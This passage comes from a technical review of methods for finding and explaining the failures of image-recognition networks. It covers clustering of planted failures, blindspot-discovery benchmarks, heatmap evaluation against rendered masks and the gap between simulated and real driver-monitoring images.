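Attaoui and colleagues planted failures by editing test images that the network had handled correctly. For all six networks, they added noise, blurred the image, darkened it to 30% of its brightness, or shrank it inside a black frame to imitate a badly configured camera. For the head-pose network, they also drew a mask, sunglasses, eyeglasses or a hand over the face. For the rear-seat network, they added an object that was missing from its training images, such as a washing machine. This gave 29 combinations of network and cause. The head-pose network has 90 images for each of its eight causes,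 plus 90 failures on unedited images.

The network was right before the edit, so the edit must have caused the failure. The logic is the same as for changing scenes that pass, but with an image editor instead of a renderer. As before, a mask might cause failures only with certain head poses.

Most of these causes are pixel edits made after rendering and do not correspond to any scene parameter. Darkening every pixel, for example, does not reproduce how shadows change when a lamp is dimmed or moved. Noise, blur, darkness and scaling account for 24 of the 29 combinations, and all four affect the whole picture. A pipeline that separates blurred images from dark ones may still be unable to separate failures caused by the lamp from those caused by the head angle.

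### Purity and coverage

The purity of a cluster is the largest share of its images that have the same planted cause. Coverage is the share of planted causes for which at least one cluster is 90% pure or better. Clusters that contain no edited images don't count.

Suppose there are four planted causes: sunglasses, masks, hands and blur. One cluster has 20 images, 19 with sunglasses and one with a mask, so its purity is 95%. Another has 10 images, 6 with masks and 4 with hands, so its purity is 60%. The average purity is 77.5%. Only sunglasses are covered, so coverage is 25%.

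High purity rarely occurs by chance, unlike some of the variance reductions discussed earlier. The gaze network's failures fall into five groups of equal size, four with planted causes and one unedited. Ten failures drawn at random would be at least 90% pure about once in 60,000 tries. Very small clusters are the exception, since two failures drawn at random would share a planted cause about 16% of the time.

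The table shows three of the best pipelines and, for comparison, one that uses K-means. None of the four uses fine-tuning. The last two columns come from a separate test with varying numbers of images per cause.

| Pipeline | Average purity | Causes covered | Clusters | Coverage, frequent causes | Coverage, infrequent causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 of 29 | 174 | 100% | 85% |
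| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 27 of 29 | 179 | 98% | 71% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 of 29 | 161 | 99% | 82% |
| VGG16, UMAP, K-means | 91.0% | 20 of 29 | 24 | 87% | 46% |

Attaoui and colleagues recommend the first pipeline, mainly because it handles infrequent causes best. Its main difference from SAFE is that it uses UMAP for compression.

Fine-tuning made the clusters much less pure. The median purity was 80% across the pipelines that used pre-trained networks without fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, it was 40% for the two density-based algorithms and 27% for K-means. The fine-tuning images did not contain the planted edits, so the networks probably learned features for head pose and gaze direction and lost the features that distinguish blurred images from sharp ones.

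Pipelines based on heatmaps or autoencoders had a median purity of 65%. Attaoui and colleagues point out that two blurred faces may have different heatmaps if one also has a shadow on the mouth and the other a shadow on the eyes. A heatmap method will then put them in different clusters. This separation may be correct, because the shadow may have contributed to the failure, but the scoring is based only on the blur.

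Neither measure depends on how many of a cause's images the clusters collect. A cause with 90 images counts as covered if two of them form a pure cluster. The recommended pipeline produces many small clusters. Three quarters have 13 images or fewer, and there are about six for every cause it covers. Attaoui and colleagues estimate that it saves an engineer 91% of the work of looking at every image, assuming that viewing a whole cluster as an animation takes no longer than viewing one image. If the engineer instead looks at five images per cluster, as the group's earlier user study suggests, the 174 clusters require viewing up to 870 of the 1,990 edited images, and the saving is closer to 56%.

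### Rare causes

An infrequent cause may still be dangerous, so the researchers built ten more sets of failing images for each network, with a random number of images for each cause. They call a cause infrequent if it accounts for less than 18% of the failing images, the median in these sets. The recommended pipeline covered all the frequent causes and 85% of the infrequent ones. Its clusters for infrequent causes had an average purity of 94%.

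But few engineers would call a cause behind 18% of failures rare. The recommended pipeline kept coverage above 90% for causes that made up between 5% and 20% of the failures. No pipeline did well for causes below 5%. DBSCAN tends to treat so few images as noise or attach them to a neighbouring cluster. An engineer who suspects a rare cause could render more scenes with it before clustering.

### SpotCheck: training a network to fail

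Another way to plant a failure is to build it into the network. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SpotCheck, which does this for simple drawings. A program draws a background and up to four types of object (squares, rectangles, circles and text) with varying sizes, colours and textures, and a small network learns to detect whether the drawing contains a square. Every feature of every drawing is known, just as the scene parameters are in a simulator.

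SpotCheck defines a blindspot by five to seven features, for example a speckled background with an orange striped square and some text. Every training picture that fits the definition has the wrong label, so the network learns to misclassify such pictures. The test pictures have correct labels. Plumb and colleagues built 100 such datasets and networks, with one to three blindspots each. The networks were about 99% accurate outside their blindspots and almost always wrong inside them. This practically rules out any other blindspots, so the researchers can also identify false reports of blindspots, which the purity study could not do. The same procedure would work with a face simulator, for example by giving the wrong label to every training picture of a head lit from the left.

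A discovery method receives the network and a set of test pictures and returns groups of pictures as suspected blindspots. For a returned group G and a true blindspot B,

precision = |G ∩ B| / |G|.

If the precision is at least 0.8, the group belongs to B. The method has found B if the groups that belong to B together contain at least 80% of B's pictures. The discovery rate is the share of true blindspots that the method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of groups it returns that belong to no true blindspot.

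Suppose a network has two blindspots, A and B, with 100 pictures each, and a method returns three groups:

- 50 pictures, 45 of them from A (precision 0.9);
- 50 others, 40 of them from A (precision 0.8);
- 40 pictures, 20 of them from B (precision 0.5).

The first two groups together contain 85% of A, so the method has found A. The third group belongs to neither blindspot. The discovery rate is 1/2 and the false discovery rate is 1/3. The discovery rate is stricter than coverage in the clustering study, where one small cluster would have been enough to cover A.

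### Four discovery methods compared

Plumb and colleagues tested three existing methods and one of their own, PlaneSpot. Barlow fits a decision tree to features from a network trained to resist deliberately misleading images. Spotlight looks for groups of errors in the failing network's internal representation of the images. Domino looks for them in the representation from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. PlaneSpot reduces the failing network's representation to two dimensions, adds the network's confidence as a third, and clusters the result.

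The researchers also planted blindspots in networks trained on photographs. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, they chose blindspots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" for a network that detects animals. In OpenImages, another collection, they chose kinds of bird.

| Method | Discovery rate, drawings | False discovery rate, drawings | Discovery rate, COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
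|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The false discovery rates look better than they are, because Plumb and colleagues excluded the networks for which a method found no blindspot. This especially helps Barlow, which found fewer than half of the blindspots. There are no false discovery rates for photographs. A network trained on photographs probably has blindspots that nobody planted, and a group that looks like a false report may be one of them.

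Discovery rates were much lower on photographs, even though the researchers had relaxed the requirements. On COCO, a group needed a precision of only 0.5 and the groups had to contain only half of the blindspot, yet PlaneSpot found only 48% of the blindspots, compared with 88% on drawings. Even 48% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers dropped the 25 of 90 cases in which the network had not learned all the intended blindspots. Narrow blindspots like "elephants with people" were harder to plant and harder to find, so the remaining cases contain a larger share of easy ones.

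The results on drawings did predict what makes a blindspot hard to find in COCO photographs. On both, the methods did worse when a network had more blindspots and, except for Spotlight on the drawings, when the blindspots were narrower. Many misses on the drawings occurred because a method merged several blindspots into one group. Plumb and colleagues looked at ten cases where PlaneSpot did this. In eight, the blindspots were visibly separate on its two-dimensional map, so the clustering step was at fault.

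A method's results also depend heavily on its settings. On a separate set of 20 networks used for tuning, PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 0.57 when it ignored the network's confidence and 0.95 when it gave confidence a small weight. An engineer who doesn't know the true blindspots can't tune the settings this way.

### Blindspots described in words

Most of these methods return groups of images, and someone still has to describe what the images in each group have in common. Plumb and colleagues propose testing such a description by collecting new images that fit it and measuring how often the network fails on them. They tested an earlier claim that an ImageNet classifier recognises tench, a freshwater fish, less well when nobody is holding the fish. On new pictures from the web, the classifier was right on 40 of 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in nets and 35 of 40 under water. They conclude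 that the original description was too broad and that the water is the problem. That seems plausible, but the difference between 40 and 35 has a p-value of about 0.055 by Fisher's exact test, so they would need more pictures to be confident.

Newer tools generate the description automatically. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) clusters an object detector's errors using features of both the detected object and its surroundings. A vision-language model then answers questions about each error, such as what the detected region contains. A language model generates up to ten rounds of follow-up questions, writes an explanation of the error and then summarises the explanations for the whole cluster. In one example, a car detector had mistaken three barrels for a car, and the wider view showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar. Yan and colleagues think the sidecar probably caused the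 error. The models only describe what is in the picture, but one could test this explanation by removing the sidecar.

In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model first proposes conditions under which a detector might fail, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits the condition, from 0 to 1, and the tool keeps the condition if errors become more common as the score rises. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the results against a new benchmark. For the benchmark, they collected errors that four detectors had made on about 12,000 photographs. Three computer-vision researchers defined 21 types of error, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to types.

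The tool produced 102 descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 74% of them to be related to one of the expert-defined types, and 90% of the types had a matching description. HiBug2, an earlier tool that combines short tags, produced 3,666 combinations. Of these, 36% matched a type, and together they covered 71% of the types. The newer tool's advantage is large, and its 102 descriptions are easier to read than 3,666 tag combinations. However, Gemini had also proposed the conditions, and as the judge it only had to decide whether two descriptions were related.

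These errors are natural, but the benchmark has fewer kinds of error than a real detector's output. Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the 21 types with the correct answer, so other errors can't mislead a tool. The expert types also describe only what the errors look like. Nobody tested their causes, for example by moving the person away from the bicycle to see whether the detector would then find it.

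In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) tested written descriptions of model weaknesses on 130 models, each with a weakness they had built in. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that checks for an attribute. For example, a bird detector might reduce its score unless the bird is on a beach. Their agent, SAIA, uses a language model to propose an attribute, generates and edits pictures to test it, and writes a sentence describing the weakness. It then generates new pictures with and without the attribute, and revises the sentence if the scores don't differ as expected.

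SAIA's sentences predicted the models' scores on newly generated pictures better than sentences from three simpler approaches did. But the agent uses much the same test to revise its sentences, so comparing them with the true description is more informative. In that comparison, for models with a strong built-in weakness, a language model acting as judge preferred SAIA's sentence over a competitor's 59% to 62% of the time, a modest lead given that 50% would mean no difference.

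Some of the 130 models have weaknesses that a language model would be unlikely to guess, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. Without these, a tool could score well by naming familiar stereotypes and learning nothing about the model. SAIA did worse on the unexpected weaknesses than on the corresponding familiar ones, but it improved with each round of testing, so it wasn't only guessing. Li and colleagues also built ten models with two attributes each. When a model needed both attributes, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, SAIA named both in four of five cases. When either was enough, it named both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. An engineer looking for several independent causes should therefore keep testing after one sentence passes.

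### Are planted failures too easy?

A network that fails on nearly every picture inside a blindspot and almost none outside it is an unusually clear case. The tench classifier, by comparison, still recognised 88% of the fish under water. Plumb and colleagues tried gentler ways of planting blindspots in 50 networks. When they mislabelled half of the pictures in a blindspot instead of all of them, 36 networks learned the intended blindspots. When they mislabelled 30%, five did. Leaving the pictures out of training, which is probably closer to how many real weaknesses arise, worked for none of the 50, although it did work for the face-recognition networks described earlier, which were weaker on the side missing from their training. Plumb and colleagues chose to mislabel every picture in a blindspot because only that worked reliably, and they say it remains an open question whether such blindspots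 differ from natural ones.

A network trained on wrong labels for the images in a blindspot has to learn to tell them apart from other pictures of squares, and its internal representation will reflect that difference. This should help methods that use the representation, such as PlaneSpot and Spotlight. Domino's discovery rate on the drawings rose from 0.64 to 0.80 when it used this representation instead of CLIP's. Plumb and colleagues suggest that the rate rose because CLIP suits photographs better than drawings, and both explanations may be right.

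They also looked at natural blindspots that earlier studies had reported in networks with ordinary training. Many were visible on a two-dimensional map, including blond men in a network that detects blond hair. But some were tiny clusters or scattered outliers, and others blended gradually into the surrounding points. Pictures of ties without people formed several separate groups, including one of cats wearing ties. A standard clustering algorithm would probably miss or split many of these blindspots.

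The clustering study has the most direct comparison. Attaoui and colleagues also ran their pipelines on natural, unedited failures of the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks, and treated closeness to each unsafe value as a cause. The table shows averages for these three networks. Coverage is easier to reach for the natural failures, because a cluster covers its most common cause even if that cause accounts for less than 90% of the cluster.

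| Pipeline | Purity, planted | Purity, natural | Coverage, planted | Coverage, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| HUDD's heatmaps, UMAP, DBSCAN | 99% | 92% | 96% | 91% |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, K-means | 100% | 65% | 100% | 47% |
| Inception-V3 with fine-tuning, UMAP, DBSCAN | 70% | 55% | 42% | 95% |

(The purity figures published for each network imply about 97%, not 100%, for the first pipeline on planted failures.)

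The recommended pipeline and the three others that combine UMAP and DBSCAN with a pre-trained network without fine-tuning did well on both planted and natural failures. This is good evidence that planted failures can identify a sound pipeline. But the K-means pipeline in the third row had a perfect score on planted failures and covered fewer than half of the natural causes, so a perfect score on planted failures doesn't guarantee good coverage of natural ones. HUDD's heatmaps gave the purest clusters on natural failures, which supports the suspicion that blur and darkness put the heatmaps at a disadvantage.

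The natural causes in this comparison are assumed, since they come from the researchers' list of unsafe values. Of the 1,580 head-pose failures, only the 865 near a listed value were given to the pipelines. For the drowsiness network, 279 of the 283 failures used had the same listed cause, an unrealistic eye with the pupil largely hidden by an eyelid. Even a random cluster of those failures would be about 99% pure, so purity on natural failures is a meaningful test only for the gaze and head-pose networks.

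## Checking heatmaps against known scene contents

Clusters have parameter values to compare with the simulator's records, and rules give conditions to render. A heatmap has neither, so the obvious check is whether its high values fall on the right objects in the image. Someone would have to outline those objects by hand in a photograph, but a renderer already computes which object each pixel shows, so it can supply exact outlines.

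### The share of a heatmap inside a mask

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, built a benchmark from CLEVR, an existing set of rendered scenes of cubes, balls and cylinders with questions about them. They rendered every scene a second time with the lamps off and a different flat colour for each object, so all pixels of one colour form that object's mask. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" refers to exactly one object, so the heatmap for the network's answer should concentrate on that object's mask.

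Their main score is the share of the heatmap that does so:

mass accuracy = (sum of heatmap values inside the mask) / (sum of heatmap values in the whole image).

A second score, rank accuracy, uses only the order of the pixel values. If the mask has K pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-valued pixels that lie inside the mask.

Suppose the target object covers four pixels with heatmap values of 5, 4, 1 and 0. Another object covers two pixels with values of 3 and 2, and all other pixels are 0. The values inside the target's mask add up to 10 and all the values add up to 15, so the mass accuracy is 10/15, or about 0.67. Two of the four highest values (5, 4, 3 and 2) are on the target, so the rank accuracy is 2/4, or 0.5.

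Squaring every value in this example raises the mass accuracy to 42/55, or 0.76, although the heatmap ranks the pixels in the same order. This matters because a heatmap usually has a value for each of the three colour channels, and researchers have to combine them. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them and reported the best one for each heatmap method. For mass accuracy, the best ways squared the values.

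### Results on CLEVR-XAI

The benchmark has 10,000 images with three to ten objects each, 39,761 simple questions about a single object, and 100,000 complex questions. Arras and colleagues tested a Relation Network, a small design from 2017 that compares pairs of image locations, taking the question into account. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and they scored only the heatmaps for these correct answers.

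The table shows seven of the methods. Gradient measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, and SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backprop passes only positive signals back through the network. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which represents the image as a coarse grid. Excitation Backprop is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation and uses nearly the same rule as HUDD's heatmaps.

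| Method | Mass on target | Rank accuracy on target | Mass on target, large targets only | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
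| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The average target covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so a heatmap with the same value everywhere would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. Every method in the table does better than that, and the best do much better.

Grad-CAM scores low partly because its heatmaps are coarse. In this network, the heatmap is a seven-by-seven grid stretched to the size of the image, so each cell covers about 330 pixels. The average small object covers only 189 pixels, so even if Grad-CAM highlighted the best cell, much of the highlighted area would fall outside the object. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55.

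Scores also depend heavily on settings. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 when its blank image was the average colour of the training images, but 0.27 when it was black, which its inventors used. Arras and colleagues chose the settings using the same questions they report scores for, so the scores are somewhat optimistic. An engineer without masks couldn't choose settings this way.

### What a mask leaves open

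A mask shows where the relevant object is, but not whether the network used it. Scoring a heatmap against the mask means assuming that it did. Arras and colleagues mention networks that recognise a "herd of sheep" in a green, hilly landscape without any sheep. If the picture did contain a few sheep and the network still relied on the hills, a heatmap that correctly highlighted the hills would get a low score, and one that wrongly highlighted the sheep would get a high one. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) makes the same point about photographs of birds, where a network may use the background.

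The assumption is fairly safe in CLEVR-XAI because the background is the same grey surface everywhere, and a network could hardly identify a ball's colour so reliably without using the ball's pixels. When Arras and colleagues scored only the colour questions, relevance propagation reached 0.87, almost the same as before. For shape questions, they concede that the network might also use an object's shadow, which the masks leave out.

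A middling score is still hard to interpret. Relevance propagation's score rose from 0.85 to 0.90 on answers for which the network's confidence was extremely high. Perhaps the network uses information from several objects when its confidence is low, in which case the more diffuse heatmap is correct.

The ranking also contradicts earlier work. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's weights with random ones and checked whether the heatmaps changed. Guided Backprop failed this test and Grad-CAM passed it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that some of those conclusions may be due to the tasks used rather than the methods.

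The CLEVR-XAI scores suggest that Guided Backprop does more than trace outlines. It puts 0.72 of its heatmap mass on objects and 0.58 on the target, so the target gets about 80% of the mass on objects, though it makes up only 16% of the object pixels. A method that only traced outlines would give the same heatmap for every question about a picture, so it could not single out the target.

### Removing a part and rendering again

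One way to test whether a network uses part of an image is to remove that part. Researchers often do this by blanking pixels, for example by painting a bird's beak grey. But the grey patch is a new object that the network may react to, and if it has the exact outline of the beak, it preserves the beak's shape. A renderer can instead draw the bird without a beak and show whatever was behind it.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a benchmark for checking explanations against known scene contents. Its cartoon birds have five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Each of the 50 species has a unique combination of parts, and the dataset contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

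Removing a bird's beak could disrupt a network's output as much as covering it with a grey patch if the network was never trained on beakless birds. So Hesse and colleagues removed random parts from half of the training images and counted as correct any species that had all the remaining parts. This keeps unfamiliar images from distorting the test, but it requires training the network for the test. An engineer with a finished head-pose network could remove a driver's sunglasses and render the image again, but a face without a nose would be as unlike the network's training images as a face with a grey patch.

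For each test image, Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time and record how far the network's score for the species drops. They also add up the heatmap values on each part. The single-deletion score compares the two orderings:

SD = 1/2 + (1/2N) Σₙ ρₙ,

where ρₙ is the rank correlation for image n, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Suppose the drops are 6 for the beak, 4 for the wings, 3 for the tail, 1 for the feet and 0 for the eyes, and the heatmap puts the wings first and the beak second but gets the rest right. Then ρ is 0.9 and the image contributes 0.95. A random ordering averages 0.5, so 0.5 is the level of chance on this score.

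Another test, the preservation check, removes every part the heatmap marks as unimportant and measures how often the network's answer stays the same. The table gives both scores for four methods on three networks. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are convolutional, and ViT-B/16 is an early vision transformer. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, and RISE covers random areas of the image and records how the output changes.

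| Method | SD, VGG16 | SD, ResNet-50 | SD, ViT-B/16 | Preserved, VGG16 | Preserved, ResNet-50 | Preserved, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 92% | 94% | 86% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 97% | 74% | 67% |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| Input×Gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 71% | 61% | 59% |

The better heatmaps identify a set of parts that is enough for the network's answer, but they rank the parts poorly. On ResNet-50, no method in the table ranks them much better than chance. The highest single-deletion score among all 24 combinations of network and method, 0.79 for RISE, corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.58. Hesse and colleagues call poor ranking a weakness of every method they examined.

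The heatmaps may be only partly at fault, because the test removes one part at a time. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, removing either one barely changes the model's output, so both look unimportant. The earlier example of the lamp and the hard pose has the same interaction problem. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately.

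The methods rank differently from one network to another. Grad-CAM, the worst method on CLEVR-XAI, has the best overall score on VGG16 here but falls well behind Integrated Gradients on the other two networks. An engineer therefore can't assume that a method's score on a published benchmark holds for a head-pose network.

The kind of change matters too, since a heatmap could correctly predict the effect of removing a bird's beak but be wrong about the effect of making it striped. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) repeats FunnyBirds' part removal, also tests heatmaps against other changes, such as giving a part a different texture, and treats these as separate questions.

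### Networks trained to reason in a known way

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, decided in advance what the network should use. Their benchmark, SMERF, consists of flat 64-by-64-pixel drawings, not 3D renders. A drawing can contain a letter A or B, a large box and a small box, placed randomly on a black background.

The labels determine what the network learns. If all pictures with a large box are labeled 1 and all others 0, regardless of the letter shown, the network has to rely on the large box. In a more complex version, the label depends on the large box when a small box is present and on the letter when the small box is absent. Kim and colleagues trained networks for seven such schemes and checked each one on every combination of objects. Accuracy was nearly perfect in most cases and never below 90%. Since the combinations differ by single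 objects, this confirms fairly directly which objects the network uses.

They then measured the share of each heatmap that fell on relevant objects and the share that fell on irrelevant ones, and called a heatmap successful if more than half of it fell on relevant objects.

When the label depended on one object, most methods passed on average, but Gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop did not. All methods did worse when irrelevant objects appeared, even though the network still ignored those objects. Only one method succeeded on every combination of objects in a complex scheme, and it did so in only one of the five. Integrated Gradients highlighted practically every object whichever scheme the network had learned, so its heatmaps could not be used to identify the scheme. With photographs of baseball stadiums behind the objects, every method fell far below the threshold in its worst cases,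 even in the simple schemes.

Some of these cases may be unfair tests of heatmaps. In the complex scheme above, the network reads the letter because the small box is absent, and an absent box has no pixels to highlight. Similarly, for the mug that the network failed to recognise without coffee in it, a heatmap may highlight the inside but can't show that coffee is missing.

### Benchmarks for newer networks

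*ConEx* (2026) and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) still use FunnyBirds to score new heatmap methods. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) introduces PseudoKitchens, which would suit a harder test. It is a set of photorealistic kitchens rendered in Blender, with the location of every ingredient. A network has to name the recipe, so one could score its heatmaps against the ingredient locations, or remove an ingredient and render the scene again.

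The broadest recent comparison, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), tests 13 heatmap methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object masks. Its localisation score has the weakness described above, because nobody knows whether a network trained on photographs used the object or its surroundings.

*CREG* (Tan, Feng and Du, 2026) examines heatmaps from vision-language models on questions about spatial relations, such as whether one object is to the left of another. The researchers converted each heatmap into a distribution of directions around the reference object and compared it with the direction in the question. Directions calculated from the two objects' bounding boxes, without any model, were 28 to 34 degrees closer to the direction in the question than those from the best heatmap method. So even a heatmap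 that covers both objects gives little evidence that the model used the relation between them.

### Heatmaps of wrong answers

Nearly all of these scores were computed on correct outputs. Arras and colleagues left out the roughly 700 simple questions that the network got wrong. The three networks in the FunnyBirds table were right on 98% to 100% of the test images, so each had at most about ten failures. SMERF's networks rely on boxes where one might expect them to read the letter, but their outputs count as correct because the labels depend on the boxes.

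Leaving out failures makes sense because, if the network relied on the wrong object, a good heatmap should highlight that object, and the mask of the right one is no longer the correct standard. But engineers who debug a network mainly need to explain failures.

Arras and colleagues show heatmaps for three confident wrong answers about colour. In one, the network predicted brown for a yellow ball. None of the methods put noticeable mass on the ball, and relevance propagation highlighted a brown cylinder nearby. In another, the network predicted brown for a red object, but relevance propagation put 88% of its mass on the correct object. These heatmaps suggest two different faults, choosing the wrong object and getting the colour of the right one wrong. The distinction is useful to an engineer because the remedies would differ.

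In the third case, the network classified a small purple cube as blue, and the scene also contained a large blue cube. Relevance propagation put only 37% of its mass on the purple cube, while Gradient put 94% there. The first heatmap suggests that the network used the wrong cube, and the second suggests that it used the right cube but misclassified its colour. Arras and colleagues favour the first explanation. Rendering the scene again with the large cube painted green would test it. If the answer changed to green, the network was using the large cube's colour.

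When explaining a failure, one must also choose which output the heatmap should explain. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) notes that many studies explain the true class, and recommends explaining the predicted class instead. In its example, a network mistakes a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the heatmap for "hammerhead" highlights the tail. A heatmap for "tiger shark" would show the evidence for a class the network didn't predict.

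According to the review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), heatmaps in user studies often helped people more when the system was wrong than when it was right. In three studies, however, they did not help with wrong outputs, presumably because they looked almost the same as the heatmaps for correct outputs.

### Why a heatmap can't name the lamp

A heatmap doesn't show which property of the highlighted pixels matters. *TextCAM* (2025) compares two models on CLEVR images, one for shape and one for colour. Their Grad-CAM heatmaps are nearly identical because both models use the object's pixels. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023), the heatmaps for "pointy nose" and "big nose" classifiers highlight the same area of the face, although the classifiers' outputs tend to move in opposite directions.

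Lamp direction and head angle are even harder to check because they don't occupy a particular region of the image, so a simulator can't supply a mask for them as it can for the nose.

Moving the lamp changes almost the whole rendered face, so if the lamp's mask consists of every pixel that changed, nearly any heatmap centred on the face would score well. A single shadow is easier to mark. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) renders 500 families of scenes in which, for example, an object's shadow belongs to a different lamp position. A heatmap could show that a network looks at such a shadow, but to find out whether the lamp's position makes the network fail, one has to move the lamp and count the failures.

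Methods that cluster failures by heatmap have the same problem. Suppose a network fails on one face because a shadow falls across the eyes and on another because of sunglasses. Both heatmaps may centre on the eyes, and the two failures may end up in one cluster. Failures with the same cause can also end up in different clusters, as with the blurred faces that had shadows in different places.

HUDD is partly protected against the first error, because a shadow and a pair of sunglasses can produce different heatmaps if different neurons respond to them. Excitation Backprop's good score on CLEVR-XAI is also encouraging, though it comes from correct answers and HUDD uses only failures. Arras and colleagues cite a study which found that heatmaps of this type hardly depend on a network's later layers. They saw no sign that this harmed the heatmaps in their own 12-layer network. If it did in a deeper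 network, HUDD would be grouping failures mostly by what the images look like.

An engineer can test whether the failures in a heatmap cluster have different causes by rendering each scene twice more, once with the lamp moved to the front and once with the head turned slightly within the same class. If some failures disappear only when the lamp is moved and others only when the head is turned, the cluster has at least two causes.

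## Whether findings on rendered images hold for real failures

If moving the lamp in a few hundred renders makes the failures disappear, an engineer has learned why the network fails on renders. The lamp may matter less, or not at all, in a car, where the network processes images of real drivers from a real camera. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026), a survey of autonomous driving research, defines the sim-to-real gap as the difference between the joint distributions of sensor inputs and outputs in simulation and in reality. To check an explanation, it helps to divide that difference into how surfaces look, what the scenes contain, and how often each kind of scene occurs.

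### What each part of the gap does to an explanation

A renderer only approximates how light scatters in skin or reflects off metal, and many renderers leave out camera noise. A network can therefore fail on a render and succeed on a photograph of the same scene, or the reverse. An explanation that is true for renders can then be false for real images. For example, if shadows have harder edges in the renders than in real life, a lamp at the side may cause failures in the simulator but not in a real car.

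Real scenes also contain things for which the simulator has no parameter, such as the teeth in the head-pose failures. A confirmed explanation is usually still true when such content is missing, but it is incomplete: the lamp does cause failures, and so does something that no render shows. The missing content can also change the lamp's effect, for example if real drivers wear glasses that reflect its light.

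Parameter values occur at different frequencies in simulation and in real driving, because the simulators behind HUDD and SAFE draw them uniformly, while real drivers spend most of their time looking at the road. A true explanation can therefore cover most simulated failures but hardly any real ones.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026), a survey of 235 studies, distinguishes two ways in which simulated tests mislead. They give false confidence when the simulator does not expose failures that happen in reality, and false alarms when simulated failures do not happen in reality. Differences in appearance can cause both. Content missing from the simulator mostly causes false confidence, because testers cannot render the scenes in which the system would have failed.

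### Weighting failures by how often scenes occur

Let p(θ) be the distribution of scene parameters in real use. If the network fails on photographs exactly where it fails on renders, then

real failure rate = ∫ F(θ) p(θ) dθ,

which is the average of the failure indicator F over real scenes. The engineer usually has N renders from a different distribution q, and can correct for this by giving each render a weight:

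real failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σₙ F(θₙ) · p(θₙ) / q(θₙ).

Take an invented head-pose network and the explanation that it fails when the head is turned by more than 50 degrees.

| | Share of renders | Share of real images | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head turned more than 50° | 40% | 1% | 60% |
| All other heads | 60% | 99% | 5% |

In 1,000 renders, the network fails on 240 of the turned heads and 30 of the others, so the explanation accounts for 89% of the failures. In 1,000 real images, it fails on 6 turned heads and about 50 others, so the explanation accounts for 11%. The explanation is equally true in both cases, since the network is 12 times as likely to fail on a turned head. The real failures it explains may also matter more than the others, because a driver with a turned head is probably not watching the road.

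In the weighted sum, each turned head has a weight of 0.025 (1% divided by 40%) and each ordinary head has a weight of 1.65. The estimated real failure rate of 5.6% therefore comes almost entirely from the 30 failures among ordinary heads, and its margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points. The engineer can improve the estimate by rendering more ordinary heads, even though most of the failures in the simulator are among turned heads.

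If nobody knows how often drivers turn their heads this far, the engineer can still calculate how common turned heads would have to be to cause more than half of the real failures. In this example, they would have to make up more than 7.7% of the images.

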